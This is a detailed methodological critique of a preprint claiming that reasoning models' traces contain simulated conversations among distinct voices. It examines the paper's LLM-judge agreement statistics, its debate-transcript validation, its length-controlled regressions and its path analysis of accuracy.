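| Extraversion | 0.103 | 0.253 |
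| Conscientiousness | −0.291 | −0.402 |
| Expertise | 0.179 | 0.250 |

The personality figures control for the number of voices. Kim and colleagues don't mention that control when they report the expertise figures, so part of the expertise gap may exist only because reasoning models have more voices.

The paper doesn't specify how it controls for the number of voices, which also matters. Diversity is always zero with one voice and becomes positive with two, but its expected value changes very little between five and six. A control that assumed the same increase for every added voice would fit this pattern badly, and the error could distort the measured difference between the models. The cleanest check would compare only traces with the same number of voices, leaving out those with one.

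The fall in the variety of conscientiousness scores is some evidence against a simple artefact. If the judge just gave more scattered scores to traces with more going on in them, variety should have risen for all five traits. Kim and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the voices are consistently dutiful, and remark in their discussion that most of DeepSeek-R1's personas were "surprisingly disciplined and hard-working!" Almost any step-by-step solution would score highly for thoroughness, which would bunch the scores near the top of the scale. But that would affect both kinds of model, so it doesn't explain why the reasoning models show less variety than the ordinary ones. The chemistry trace doesn't help explain the difference either, since its conscientiousness scores vary slightly more than its agreeableness scores.

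Neuroticism and agreeableness show the largest increases. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the voices more often disagree with and challenge one another. The worked example suggests a simpler reading, that reasoning traces mix ordinary calculation with doubt and fault-finding, and the questionnaire scores the doubt as neuroticism and the fault-finding as low agreeableness. If so, the personality results largely repeat the judge's counts of tension and conflict.

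Kim and colleagues also compare the pattern with research on human teams, in which variety in extraversion and neuroticism helps a team and variety in conscientiousness hurts it. The directions match for all three traits, although extraversion has the smallest increase of the four traits that rose. The comparison assumes that "neuroticism" means the same thing in a person as in a passage of hesitant reasoning about chemistry. Popular accounts can easily omit this qualification. In his announcement, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper*, Evans mentions "high variance in Big 5 personality traits like neuroticism and openness" but leaves out agreeableness, where the gap between the models is at least about twice as large as for openness.

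### What the questionnaire measures

Psychologists often ask people to rate the personality of someone they know, but those raters have seen the person in many situations. The judge rates a voice from a single trace, and the voice doesn't exist outside that trace. The judge also has to decide that the voice exists before rating it.

Recent studies suggest that consistent answers from a language model are weak evidence of a personality. Most of these studies ask models about themselves or about an assigned persona. Gemini's task here was slightly different, though answering "as if you were that agent" comes close to playing a persona. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), eleven models took the full 44-statement Big Five Inventory. When they answered in a persona, their answers to statements about the same trait agreed about as well as people's do, with an average Cronbach's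 alpha (a standard measure of this agreement) between 0.79 and 0.86. Yet their scores barely correlated with their behavior, at about 0.06 to 0.07. The models had evidently learned which answers go together, and that was enough to produce a believable profile.

Gemini could do the same for a fragment of text. After attributing a passage to a "Critical Verifier", it can fill in a coherent questionnaire from general knowledge of what critical people are like. This would explain how a passage about molecules could receive a definite score for sociability.

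The form of the questions also matters. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared direct statements with questions about imagined scenarios. Both were meant to measure the same characteristics, but their rankings of the 25 models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.067. The models' self-descriptions formed five stable groups, but none correlated reliably with a Big Five trait. The finding about the Big Five is less secure, because with only 25 models a moderate correlation can easily miss the threshold for significance, and the largest was 0.53. Still, it is a reason to doubt that five traits developed for people are the natural way to describe text from a model.

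*FATE-5* (2026), which concerns the control of personality traits in language models, recommends using several questionnaires and question formats. Kim and colleagues used one questionnaire, with two statements per trait, and they don't report repeating it on the same trace. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a study of the gap between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour, collected 27 answers to each statement from each model by varying the prompt and temperature and repeating each combination three times. With two statements per trait, a one-step change in a single answer moves the trait score by half a point, about as much as the neuroticism gap between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Averaging over thousands of traces would remove random changes but not a consistent bias in the judge's answers.

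The scores still summarize how differently the parts of a trace read to Gemini, and by that measure the reasoning models' traces read as more varied. Showing that a voice has a character of its own would require testing whether that character stays the same across the voice's turns. One way would be to split each voice's turns into two halves at random, have the judge rate the halves without knowing which belong together, and check whether two halves of one voice resemble each other more than they resemble the other voices. The test could also remove the opening words of each turn to rule out the effect of words like "but". Kim and colleagues report no such test, and their checks on human debates cover the speakers' expertise but not their personalities.

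## Checking the automatic judge against people and human debates

Kim and colleagues checked the judge's counts of behaviours by comparing Gemini-2.5-Pro with a human rater and with GPT-5.2. They checked how it divides text into voices by running it on transcripts of human debates, where the speakers are on record, because there is no such record for a reasoning trace.

### Agreement on the counts

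The figures below are intraclass correlations (ICCs), where 1 is perfect agreement:

| What the judge counted | Agreement with the human rater | Agreement with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | .634 | .856 |
| Perspective shift | .737 | .849 |
| Conflict of perspectives | .864 | .912 |
| Reconciliation | .664 | .804 |
| Asking (three roles merged) | .836 | .939 |
| Giving (three roles merged) | .666 | .864 |
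| Positive (three roles merged) | .870 | .939 |
| Negative (three roles merged) | .779 | .838 |
| Verification | .981 | .995 |
| Backtracking | .921 | .829 |
| Subgoal setting | .559 | .810 |
| Backward chaining | .578 | .756 |

The first eight rows, which cover the conversational behaviours and the socio-emotional roles, have an average ICC of .756 for the human rater and .875 for GPT-5.2. Kim and colleagues call both substantial. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC between .5 and .75 is only moderate, and three of the four conversational behaviours fall in that range against the human rater. Question-answering has the weakest agreement of the eight, and it is also the behaviour that most separates the reasoning models from their ordinary counterparts.

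Kim and colleagues give a sample size only in their passage on the cognitive behaviours, where they report 30 traces from the benchmark problems and 50 from the training experiment. The other figures probably come from the same 80 traces, though the paper doesn't confirm this. *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper* mentions "human raters", but Kim and colleagues refer to only one.

The six models and six benchmarks make 36 combinations, so 30 benchmark traces are too few to include one from each. The other 50 traces come from one small model doing one kind of arithmetic puzzle, which may explain the nearly perfect score for verification. Those traces contain many remarks such as "This equals 31, not 14", and the judge's prompt uses similar sentences as examples of verification. Two raters would hardly disagree about such remarks, but they might well disagree about what counts as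 checking a result in a long argument about molecules.

The preprint has no confidence intervals for these figures. If the question-answering figure comes from all 80 traces, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about .48 to .75. If only the 30 benchmark traces are relevant to the main comparison, and agreement on them was the same, the interval widens to about .36 to .81. The judge and the human were clearly responding to some of the same things, but there are too few traces to establish how closely they agreed.

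### What this version of the ICC ignores

There are several versions of the ICC. Kim and colleagues used ICC(3,1), which rewards two raters for being consistent with each other, even if one always counts higher. For two raters it is

$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{MS_{\text{traces}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{traces}} + MS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $MS_{\text{traces}}$ measures how much the traces differ from one another. $MS_{\text{error}}$ measures the disagreement that remains after allowing for any difference between the raters' average counts.

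Suppose a human finds 1, 2, 3 and 4 questions in four traces, and the judge finds 4, 5, 6 and 7. The judge is three too high every time, so $MS_{\text{error}}$ is zero and the ICC is a perfect 1. ICC(2,1), a version that measures whether the two sets of counts match, would be about .27.

A constant excess would cancel out in a comparison of average counts. But for their main comparisons, Kim and colleagues turn each count into a yes if the behaviour occurs more than once and a no otherwise. Suppose the four traces above came from a reasoning model, and an ordinary model's four traces have true counts of 0, 0, 1 and 1. By the human's counts, three of the reasoning model's traces get a yes and none of the ordinary model's do. Adding three to every count gives all eight a yes, so the difference disappears. With other numbers, an excess could widen a difference instead. Each rater's average count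 would reveal any such excess, but the preprint doesn't include those averages for the checked sample.

### Why agreement between two models counts for less

Gemini agreed more closely with GPT-5.2 than with the human rater on eleven of the twelve measures, all except backtracking. This may be partly because people make more mistakes. DeepSeek-R1's traces contain about 58 acts of giving on average, and anyone counting that many by hand will sometimes lose track.

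The two models could also share mistakes. They were trained on much of the same kind of text, so both might treat "Wait" as a sign of conflict even when there is none. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) summarizes known problems with automatic judges, including a bias related to text length and judgments based on associations learned in training rather than on the text at hand. If Gemini and GPT-5.2 share a bias, it will raise their agreement. Earlier research surveyed in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that people and models are both biased annotators, but in different ways and to different degrees. A human rater is therefore more likely than a second model to expose a model's errors.

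With only one human, it's impossible to tell whether .634 is a poor result. Two people might agree no better on what counts as a question that the trace later answers, or they might agree almost perfectly, which would mean the judge is missing something people find obvious. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested automatic judges against nine human annotators, whose scores had an average pairwise correlation of .967, so unreliable annotators could hardly explain disagreement with the judges. For *Tiny Moves* (2026), two people labelled errors using the exact prompt that the model received, without seeing each other's labels or the model's. The researchers could then compare human-human agreement with human-model agreement on equal terms.

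The judge and the people have to be compared on equal terms. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge agreed with the average of three people's scores more than the people agreed with one another. The researchers thought this was probably because averaging smooths out individual noise, which would make the average easier for the judge to match. For the societies-of-thought study, it would help to have a second person count the same traces and to keep each person's counts separate.

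Good agreement with people on one task also doesn't guarantee it on another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an automatic judge's scores correlated with those of three human raters at .575 for image generation, .171 for outreach and .156 for making up acronyms. The low figures are a reason for caution about the parts of Gemini's work that nobody compared with a human's, such as the personality questionnaire. They don't suggest that its counts are equally bad, because the scores were ratings of quality, which are more subjective than counts.

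### Errors that differ between kinds of trace

A judge can make many mistakes without distorting a comparison, provided that it makes them equally often in both groups. If it makes them more often in one group, it can produce a difference that isn't there. Suppose that a behaviour is truly present in a share $p$ of traces, that the judge detects it in a share $t$ of those, and that it wrongly reports it in a share $f$ of the rest. The share it reports is

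$$pt + (1-p)f$$

In a hypothetical case, conflict is present in 40% of both models' traces, and the judge detects 90% of the real cases in each. The reasoning model's traces are full of "but" and "wait", and the judge wrongly reports conflict in 30% of those without it. The ordinary model's prose is plainer, and its false-alarm rate is 5%. The judge would report conflict in 54% of the reasoning traces and 39% of the ordinary ones, a gap of 15 percentage points even though the true rates are equal.

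A single ICC for a mixed sample can hide such a problem. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), three language models judged whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing, and two people scored the same 102 pairs. Over all pairs, the models' scores correlated with the human scores at .86 to .92. Among the true matches, under prompts that showed the entries' names, the correlations were only .23 to .41. The high overall correlations came largely from the easy distinction between matching and non-matching pairs.

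The 80 traces in Kim and colleagues' sample could have a similar split, between long traces with many of the behaviours and short ones with few. A judge that could only tell these two kinds apart would still get a fairly high ICC. Separate figures for reasoning and ordinary models would show whether the judge also counts well within each kind. They would also make it possible to correct for the judge's errors with the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which builds a judge's rates of detection and false alarm into the final estimate and can allow for rates that vary between groups of items. According to the same paper, most researchers either treat the judge's output as the truth or use rougher fixes, such as combining several prompts.

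### The debate test

The debates come from Intelligence Squared, an American public debate series in which two teams argue for and against a motion and the audience votes before and after. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) introduced the collection as a dataset of 108 debates held between 2006 and 2015. Each debate has a moderator and two or three experts per team. On average, the two teams speak 12,801 words in 117 turns.

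Kim and colleagues used 1,196 "conversations" with two to eight participants. Every full debate has at least four debaters and a moderator, so the conversations with two or three participants must be excerpts. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) used 118 debates, a slightly larger set than theirs, and even that many would mean about ten excerpts per debate. Kim and colleagues don't explain in the preprint how they cut the excerpts.

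For each conversation, they removed the speaker labels and joined the remaining text into a single block, so that it had the same format as a reasoning trace. Gemini then had to work out how many people were speaking, where each turn began and who said what. Its results were:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of speakers | Rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number |
| Number of turns | Rank correlation of 0.89 with the true number |
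| Who said each word, two speakers | 82% correct |
| Who said each word, three speakers | 76% correct |
| Who said each word, four speakers | 69% correct |
| Variety of expertise | Rank correlation of 0.55 with the variety in the speakers' biographies |

A rank correlation measures how closely two lists put things in the same order. If four conversations had 2, 3, 4 and 5 speakers and the judge guessed 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The 0.86 shows that the judge tends to find more voices where there are more speakers, not that it usually gets the number right. The preprint doesn't give the share of conversations where the judge got the exact number, which would be a more direct measure of accuracy.

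The published confidence interval for the 0.86 correlation is 0.84 to 0.87. Its test statistic matches what the usual formula gives for 1,196 independent conversations, but excerpts from the same debate share speakers and a subject. Treating the 108 debates as the independent units would widen the interval to about 0.80 to 0.90, which is still a strong correlation. Length is a more serious worry. Longer excerpts probably have more speakers, so a judge that guessed more voices for longer texts would produce some of the correlation without distinguishing the speakers. Reasoning traces are longer than ordinary ones, so the same bias would favour the study's hypothesis.

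### Matching voices to speakers

The accuracy for individual tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models process) is harder to attribute to length. To calculate it, Kim and colleagues first had to match the judge's voices to the speakers, since "voice 1" could be any of them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total agreement.

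Suppose Ann and Ben speak 100 words between them, and the judge divides the text into three voices:

| | Words really spoken by Ann | Words really spoken by Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Voice 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Voice 2 | 5 | 30 |
| Voice 3 | 15 | 0 |

The best pairing matches voice 1 with Ann and voice 2 with Ben, which makes 70 words correct. Voice 3 has no partner left, so its 15 words count as errors even though Ann spoke all of them. The score therefore penalizes a judge that splits one speaker into two. This counts in the judge's favour, because its prompt encourages it to start a new voice at almost any change of approach. A judge that took this literally would have split every debater into several voices and scored badly.

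The judge's accuracy falls as the number of speakers grows, but the task also gets harder. If everyone spoke equally, random guessing would be right about 50% of the time with two speakers, 33% with three and 25% with four. The judge covered 64% of the distance between random guessing and perfect accuracy with two speakers, 64% with three and 59% with four, so by that measure its performance hardly declines.

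Kim and colleagues also give a weighted accuracy of 73%, which they describe in two ways. In the main text, the weights come from the number of voices the judge found in reasoning traces, but in the figure caption, 73% is the accuracy "across all conversations". If the main text is right, the 73% estimates how well the judge would do on debates with the same mix of voice counts as the traces. It isn't the judge's accuracy on the traces themselves, because they have no true speakers to compare with.

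*From Who Said What to Who They Are* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model to attribute speech. Software first separated the speakers by sound, then the model corrected doubtful labels using the meaning of the conversation. One error it corrected was the "split speaker", where the software had given one person two labels. This result makes it more believable that a model can follow speakers through a text, but the model started with labels from the audio, and every recording had real speakers to find.

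### How debates differ from reasoning traces

*A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper* calls the debate test "strong validation" that the judge can identify perspectives. That is right for speakers in a debate, but debates contain cues that reasoning traces don't. Debaters refer to and answer their opponents, and a moderator calls on speakers. Kim and colleagues removed the speaker labels, but they don't mention removing names spoken aloud.

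The teams also use different words. Zhang and colleagues picked out the words that most distinguished the two sides' opening statements. In a debate on the prospects of millennials, one side's words included "debt" and "boomer", and the other's included "volunteer" and "engage". In the discussion that followed, teams still used their own side's words more than their opponents'. A reader who has lost track of the speaker can therefore often tell which side is speaking from the words. But in DeepSeek-R1's chemistry trace, all five voices discuss the same few molecules, so the judge has to rely more on words such as "but" and on the kind of reasoning step.

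The expertise test also has weaknesses. Both the judge's measure of variety and the biography-based measure tend to rise with the number of speakers, so part of the 0.55 may come from counting speakers correctly. The essay calls this check only "moderately convincing" and the personality scores interesting but not definitive. Debaters are also chosen for their knowledge of the topic and may mention their jobs. A passage in a reasoning trace has no biography, so the judge's description of its expertise cannot be right or wrong.

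### Whether Gemini already knew the debates

The debates are public, and Zhang and colleagues posted their processed transcripts online in 2016. Gemini-2.5-Pro's training data may well have included some of the debates, with the speakers' names. The model could then have identified a debate and used memorized information about who took part, which would help it estimate the number of speakers and, even more, their expertise. Kim and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

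The errors are some evidence that Gemini had not memorized the transcripts word for word. If it had, it should have attributed far more than 82% of the words correctly when there were only two speakers. Partial memorization is harder to rule out. Repeating the test on private recordings, or on debates held after Gemini's training data ended, would settle the question.

### The missing single-author test

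Every conversation in the debate test has at least two speakers, so the test can't measure how often the judge finds several voices in something one person wrote or said. This is the error that would most undermine the idea of a society of thought.

One-voice texts are common in the study's main data. *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper* estimates from the published chart that the judge found an average of 2.9 voices in reasoning models' traces and 1.4 in ordinary models' traces. Since every trace has at least one voice, at least 60% of the ordinary traces must have had exactly one. The comparison therefore depends on the judge's ability to tell one voice from two or more, which the debates never tested.

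The ordinary models' traces show that the judge doesn't split every text into several voices, but most of those traces lack the hesitations and corrections of a reasoning trace. A proper control would be a text with a single known author and many second thoughts. Essays would test whether the judge reports a second voice when a writer raises an objection and answers it. Mathematical proofs would test how it responds when the writer changes method or checks a result, although a finished proof usually leaves out false starts.

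Think-aloud transcripts, in which people say what they are thinking as they solve a problem, are the closest match, and two large collections exist. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) has nearly 5,000 transcripts from people playing the Game of 24, a simpler relative of the arithmetic puzzle in Kim and colleagues' training experiment. The researchers also had language models turn the transcripts into maps of the steps each person tried. The best models agreed with human coders almost as well as the coders agreed with one another, so it is feasible to label such transcripts automatically.

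*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) includes 1,346 transcripts from 236 people, along with traces from 15 language models on the same 30 problems. Someone could give both sets to Gemini with the original voice prompt. The human transcripts have a median length of only 326 words, so the comparison would need to allow for length.

If Gemini found only one voice in nearly all the transcripts of individual people thinking aloud, an average of 2.9 in reasoning traces would be much stronger evidence of simulated voices. If it found about three, reasoning models would still differ from ordinary ones, but the difference might only be that reasoning models write the way people think aloud. Kim and colleagues could reply that human thought is an internal conversation, as Bakhtin held, but then the voice count couldn't distinguish a simulated group from one person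 working through a problem.

Researchers could also use the same transcripts for a harder version of the debate test. They could interleave passages from two people who were solving the same problem separately, then ask the judge how many speakers there were. The correct answer would be two, but the text would have no names, moderator or opposing sides to indicate that.

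## Comparing reasoning models with ordinary models

Kim and colleagues based every comparison between the models on the judge's counts. They compared two pairs of related models, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-IT, using regression, which estimates how an outcome differs between groups while holding other measured variables constant.

### The regression

For each behaviour, they fitted this equation to all 49,572 traces:

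$$Y_{ij} = \sum_{m}\beta_m\,\text{Model}_{m,ij} + \gamma\log(\text{Len}_{ij}) + \alpha + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the problem and $j$ is the trace. The other symbols are:

- $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the behaviour occurs more than once in the trace, and 0 otherwise.
- $\beta_m$ is the difference between model $m$ and the ordinary model it is compared with.
- $\text{Len}_{ij}$ is the number of words in the trace, and $\gamma$ is the effect of its logarithm.
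- $\mu_i$ is a fixed effect, a separate baseline for each problem.
- $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains unexplained.

All six models answered the same problems, so the fixed effects limit each comparison to traces for the same problem. If a chemistry question produces a lot of self-questioning in every model's trace, that question's baseline accounts for it.

Since the outcome is either 0 or 1, a coefficient is a difference in probability. The coefficient for question-answering in DeepSeek-R1 is 0.345, or 34.5 percentage points. If 40 of every 100 DeepSeek-V3 traces had more than one instance of question-answering, the regression would predict that 74 or 75 of every 100 DeepSeek-R1 traces would too, for the same problems and at the same length. An increase of 34.5 *per cent* would only raise the number from 40 to about 54.

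The caption of the study's main chart describes these as traces "containing" a behaviour, but a trace with exactly one instance counts as having none.

### Why length matters

Longer traces have more room for conversational exchanges. Suppose two models both ask and answer a question once every 500 words on average, at random points. A 500-word trace would contain more than one such exchange about 26% of the time, and a 2,000-word trace about 91% of the time. Without controlling for length, a model that writes 2,000-word traces would seem far more conversational than one that writes 500-word traces, even though both ask and answer questions at the same rate.

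The adjustment assumes that the probability follows a straight line in the logarithm of length, so each quadrupling of length adds the same amount. In the example above, though, going from 500 to 2,000 words adds 65 percentage points, while going from 2,000 to 8,000 can add no more than nine, because the probability can't exceed 100%. This matters because the two kinds of model probably don't often write traces of similar length, and the estimated difference "at the same length" then depends heavily on the assumed line. DeepSeek-R1's traces average about 58 acts of giving information, opinions or suggestions, against about 15 for DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that they are several times as long. Comparing only traces of similar length would be a useful check, but the preprint doesn't include one.

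The behaviours themselves lengthen a trace, since a model that stops to question itself writes more words. Controlling for length can therefore remove part of a real difference between the models. The raw counts measure how much of a behaviour a typical trace contains, while the adjusted coefficients measure whether there is more of it than expected for the trace's length.

### Results for the conversational behaviours

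The table has the adjusted differences in percentage points, followed by the average raw counts per trace:

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | Raw counts | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B-IT | Raw counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 34.5 | 6.74 and 3.07 | 45.9 | 6.68 and 2.35 |
| Perspective shift | 21.3 | 3.47 and 1.09 | 37.8 | 5.41 and 0.79 |
| Conflict of perspectives | **1.2** | 3.19 and 1.50 | 29.3 | 5.27 and 0.97 |
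| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 1.97 and 0.61 | 34.4 | 2.52 and 0.41 |

The most important result is that conflict does not differ detectably between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 once length is controlled. The estimated difference is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 2.7 (p = 0.127). The study included enough problems to detect a difference of about 1.5 points.

Kim and colleagues report this result for conflict only in a supplementary table. In the main text, they write that both reasoning models show conversational behaviours "far more frequently", then list three behaviours for DeepSeek-R1 and four for QwQ-32B without noting the omission. In their discussion, they include "generating and resolving conflicts" among the patterns that rarely occur in ordinary models even after length control, but only one of the two model pairs supports that claim for conflict.

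DeepSeek-R1's raw count of conflicts is still about twice DeepSeek-V3's. Length probably explains much of the difference, and the threshold may explain some of the rest. If DeepSeek-V3 often reaches two conflicts, further conflicts in DeepSeek-R1's trace don't change the yes-or-no outcome. Repeating the regression with other thresholds, or with conflicts per thousand words, would help separate these explanations.

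The null result fits poorly with the idea of an internal debate. Kim and colleagues interpret the wide range of agreeableness among DeepSeek-R1's voices as a sign that the voices disagree more often, but the direct measure of disagreement is hardly higher than for DeepSeek-V3. Reconciliation does increase. In the raw averages, DeepSeek-R1 has about six reconciliations for every ten conflicts and DeepSeek-V3 has about four. The two models may differ more in how often they settle objections than in how often they raise them. The averages can't confirm this, because the judge did not record which conflict each reconciliation resolved.

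The difference in question-answering, the largest in both pairs, also needs a qualification. The judge found an average of 3.07 instances in DeepSeek-V3's traces, but only about 0.01 requests for information, opinions or suggestions in the same traces under the prompt for Bales's roles. It also scored one instance of question-answering in DeepSeek-V3's printed answer to the chemistry problem, which contains no question. One of the prompt's examples is "Let's try X...? This gives us Y", so the judge may be counting any proposed step followed by its result. Reasoning models often try things out, which could account for part of the 34.5-point difference.

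The four ordinary models have fairly similar averages despite ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't seem to produce these behaviours. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B-IT, averages 3.16 for question-answering with a standard deviation of 18.05, which is only possible if some traces have counts above 100. The model probably got stuck repeating itself in a few of them. This is a good reason to use a yes-or-no outcome, which counts a trace with 500 repetitions the same as a trace with two.

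### Results for the socio-emotional roles

The regression for the four groups of roles is the same. These are again differences in percentage points after length control:

| Group of roles | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Giving | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Positive | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Negative | 16.2 | 45.0 |

Nearly every trace from every model contains more than one act of giving, so a yes-or-no measure can barely show a difference between models. The small negative figures for giving therefore don't mean that reasoning models give less.

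The largest figure in the table is QwQ-32B's 45 points for negative roles, and most of the underlying acts are expressions of uncertainty. For DeepSeek-R1, the raw gap is wider for disagreement than for conflict of perspectives, at 2.56 acts per trace against 0.49. This is some evidence that DeepSeek-R1 disagrees more, but the preprint has no coefficient for disagreement alone that controls for length.

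### Do harder problems produce more conversation?

If conversation helps a model reason, it might be more common on difficult problems. Kim and colleagues measured difficulty by having Gemini-2.5-Pro rate each problem from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult) and by counting how many of the four ordinary models got it wrong. The two measures agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.53 over 7,738 problems. On 50 problems that GPT-5.2 also rated, its ratings and Gemini's had an intraclass correlation of 0.745.

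By both measures, the DeepSeek-R1 traces that contain conversational behaviours come from harder problems on average than the traces without them. The same is true of most of the roles, apart from giving information and opinions. The authors conclude that difficulty "preferentially" activates conversational reasoning, and they contrast GPQA's graduate-level science questions with boolean expressions, which are short strings of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" to evaluate. These are the averages for some of the tasks:

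| Task | Gemini's rating | Ordinary models wrong, out of 4 | Question-answering | Shifts | Conflicts | Reconciliations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, main set | 5.50 | 2.30 | 6.19 | 6.94 | 6.01 | 2.83 |
| MATH, geometry | 4.35 | 2.43 | 8.32 | 5.75 | 4.13 | 3.39 |
| Logical fallacies | 4.15 | 0.69 | 2.82 | 3.96 | 2.05 | 1.22 |
| Boolean expressions | 1.17 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 1.46 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
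| Logical deduction | 1.08 | 0.43 | 2.68 | 3.84 | 3.12 | 1.48 |

GPQA has twelve times as many conflicts per trace as boolean expressions, but these averages appear not to be adjusted for length. Neither the table's notes nor the description of the difficulty measures mentions such an adjustment. A multi-step synthesis takes far more words to work through than "not true or false", so a model that voiced conflict at a constant rate per word would still produce a large gap. The regression's fixed effects can't separate difficulty from length, because they absorb all differences between problems, including difficulty. A suitable test would use only DeepSeek-R1's traces and relate each count to difficulty and length together.

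The ratio of conflicts to shifts is a little more informative than the counts, since extra length should raise all the counts together. GPQA traces have nearly as many conflicts as shifts, while traces for boolean expressions have about a third as many conflicts as shifts. Something other than length seems to differ between those two tasks, but it may not be difficulty, since logical deduction has the lowest difficulty rating of all and a ratio almost as high as GPQA's.

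The "societies of thought" study names "basic logical deduction" as a task with minimal conversational behaviour, yet its traces average 3.12 conflicts, more than those for logical fallacies, which Gemini rated much harder. Geometry traces also contain more question-answering than GPQA traces, despite a lower difficulty rating. The kind of problem clearly matters, and difficulty alone leaves much of the pattern unexplained.

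These averages also differ from the overall ones for two behaviours. The full table's twenty tasks cover 5,047 of the 8,262 problems and average about 4.0 instances of question-answering, while DeepSeek-R1's overall average is 6.74. The remaining problems would need to average about 11 to make up the difference, but no task in the table exceeds 8.32. Perspective shifts average more in the table (about 4.4) than overall (3.47). The averages for conflicts and reconciliations fit the overall ones well. If the table describes DeepSeek-R1, as the text implies, the counts of questions and shifts may come from a different round of labelling, and comparisons between tasks on those two behaviours are less trustworthy.

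### Dividing the accuracy advantage into paths

To connect the behaviours with accuracy, Kim and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, a set of regressions in which the outcome of one can be an input to another. It divides the accuracy advantage of reasoning models into four paths:

- **Social:** reasoning models show more of the eight social behaviours (the four conversational behaviours and the four groups of roles), and these are associated with correct answers.
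- **Cognitive:** reasoning models show more verification, backtracking, subgoal setting or backward chaining, and these are associated with correct answers.
- **Social–cognitive:** the social behaviours accompany more of the cognitive ones, which are associated with correct answers.
- **Direct:** the advantage that remains after accounting for all twelve behaviours.

The size of an indirect path is the product of the coefficients along it. If reasoning models had four more questions per trace than ordinary models, and each question was associated with a 0.01 increase in the probability of a correct answer, the path through questions would contribute 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

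The published table labels the model variable "DeepSeek-R1", but its numbers compare both reasoning models together with all four ordinary ones. For perspective shifts, the two reasoning models average 4.44 and the four ordinary models 1.17, a difference of 3.27, which matches the table's 3.273. The difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 alone would be only 2.38. The path model therefore doesn't pair each reasoning model with the ordinary model that shares its base, and part of the reasoning models' advantage comes from including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the comparison.

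The figures also show that the path model adjusts for length when predicting accuracy but not when predicting the social behaviours. It therefore uses the full difference in conflict, even though most of that difference disappears for DeepSeek-R1 in the earlier regression. It also uses counts, so the few Llama traces with very large totals can influence it.

### What the social path consists of

The authors report only a total for the social path, 0.07. Multiplying their published coefficients shows where it comes from:

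| Social behaviour | Extra instances per trace in reasoning models | Change in accuracy per instance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive roles | 4.017 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Question-answering | 4.013 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Asking | 3.276 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Reconciliation | 1.748 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Giving | 46.810 | 0.000 | between −0.023 and 0 |
| Negative roles | 9.177 | −0.001 | −0.009 |
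| Conflict of perspectives | 2.764 | −0.006 | −0.017 |
| Perspective shift | 3.273 | −0.006 | −0.020 |

The contribution of giving is uncertain because its coefficient is slightly negative but rounds to zero, and reasoning models have many more acts of giving. Only four of the eight coefficients in the third column are statistically distinguishable from zero. The coefficients for positive roles and question-answering are positive, and those for shifts and conflicts are negative.

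Positive roles, which are mostly acts of agreement, contribute about 0.080, slightly more than the whole social path. Conflicts and shifts, the behaviours closest to a debate, together reduce the total by about 0.037. In the study's model, more disagreement is therefore associated with lower accuracy when the other behaviours are held constant.

Disagreement might still help indirectly, by prompting the model to check its work, but the estimated effect is tiny. Conflict is associated with slightly more verification, which has a positive coefficient for accuracy, and with more backtracking, which has a negative one. Its net contribution through all four cognitive behaviours is less than 0.001. Most of the 0.01 in the social–cognitive path comes from giving, which the study classes as typical of a monologue.

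The negative coefficient on disagreement does not prove that disagreement does harm. Backtracking also has a negative coefficient, although earlier research linked it to accurate reasoning. A model that is stuck will object to its own ideas, change approach and backtrack, and it is also more likely to reach a wrong answer. The fixed effects control for how hard a problem is in general, but not for a particular model's trouble with it on a particular attempt, which could easily explain the negative coefficients. Still, these coefficients mean that the path analysis does not support the idea that disagreement drives accuracy, and that its support for "social behaviours" comes mostly from agreement.

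### The direct effect has two values

According to the preprint's text, the direct effect is 0.06 and the total effect is 0.26. The table of coefficients has a direct effect of 0.253. The choice makes a large difference to the main claim, that social behaviours explain more than 20% of the advantage. The authors calculate this share by dividing the social and social–cognitive paths by the sum of all the paths:

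| Direct effect | Sum of all paths | Share due to social behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06, from the text | 0.06 + 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.00 = 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.14 = 57% |
| 0.253, from the table | 0.253 + 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.00 = 0.333 | 0.08 / 0.333 = 24% |

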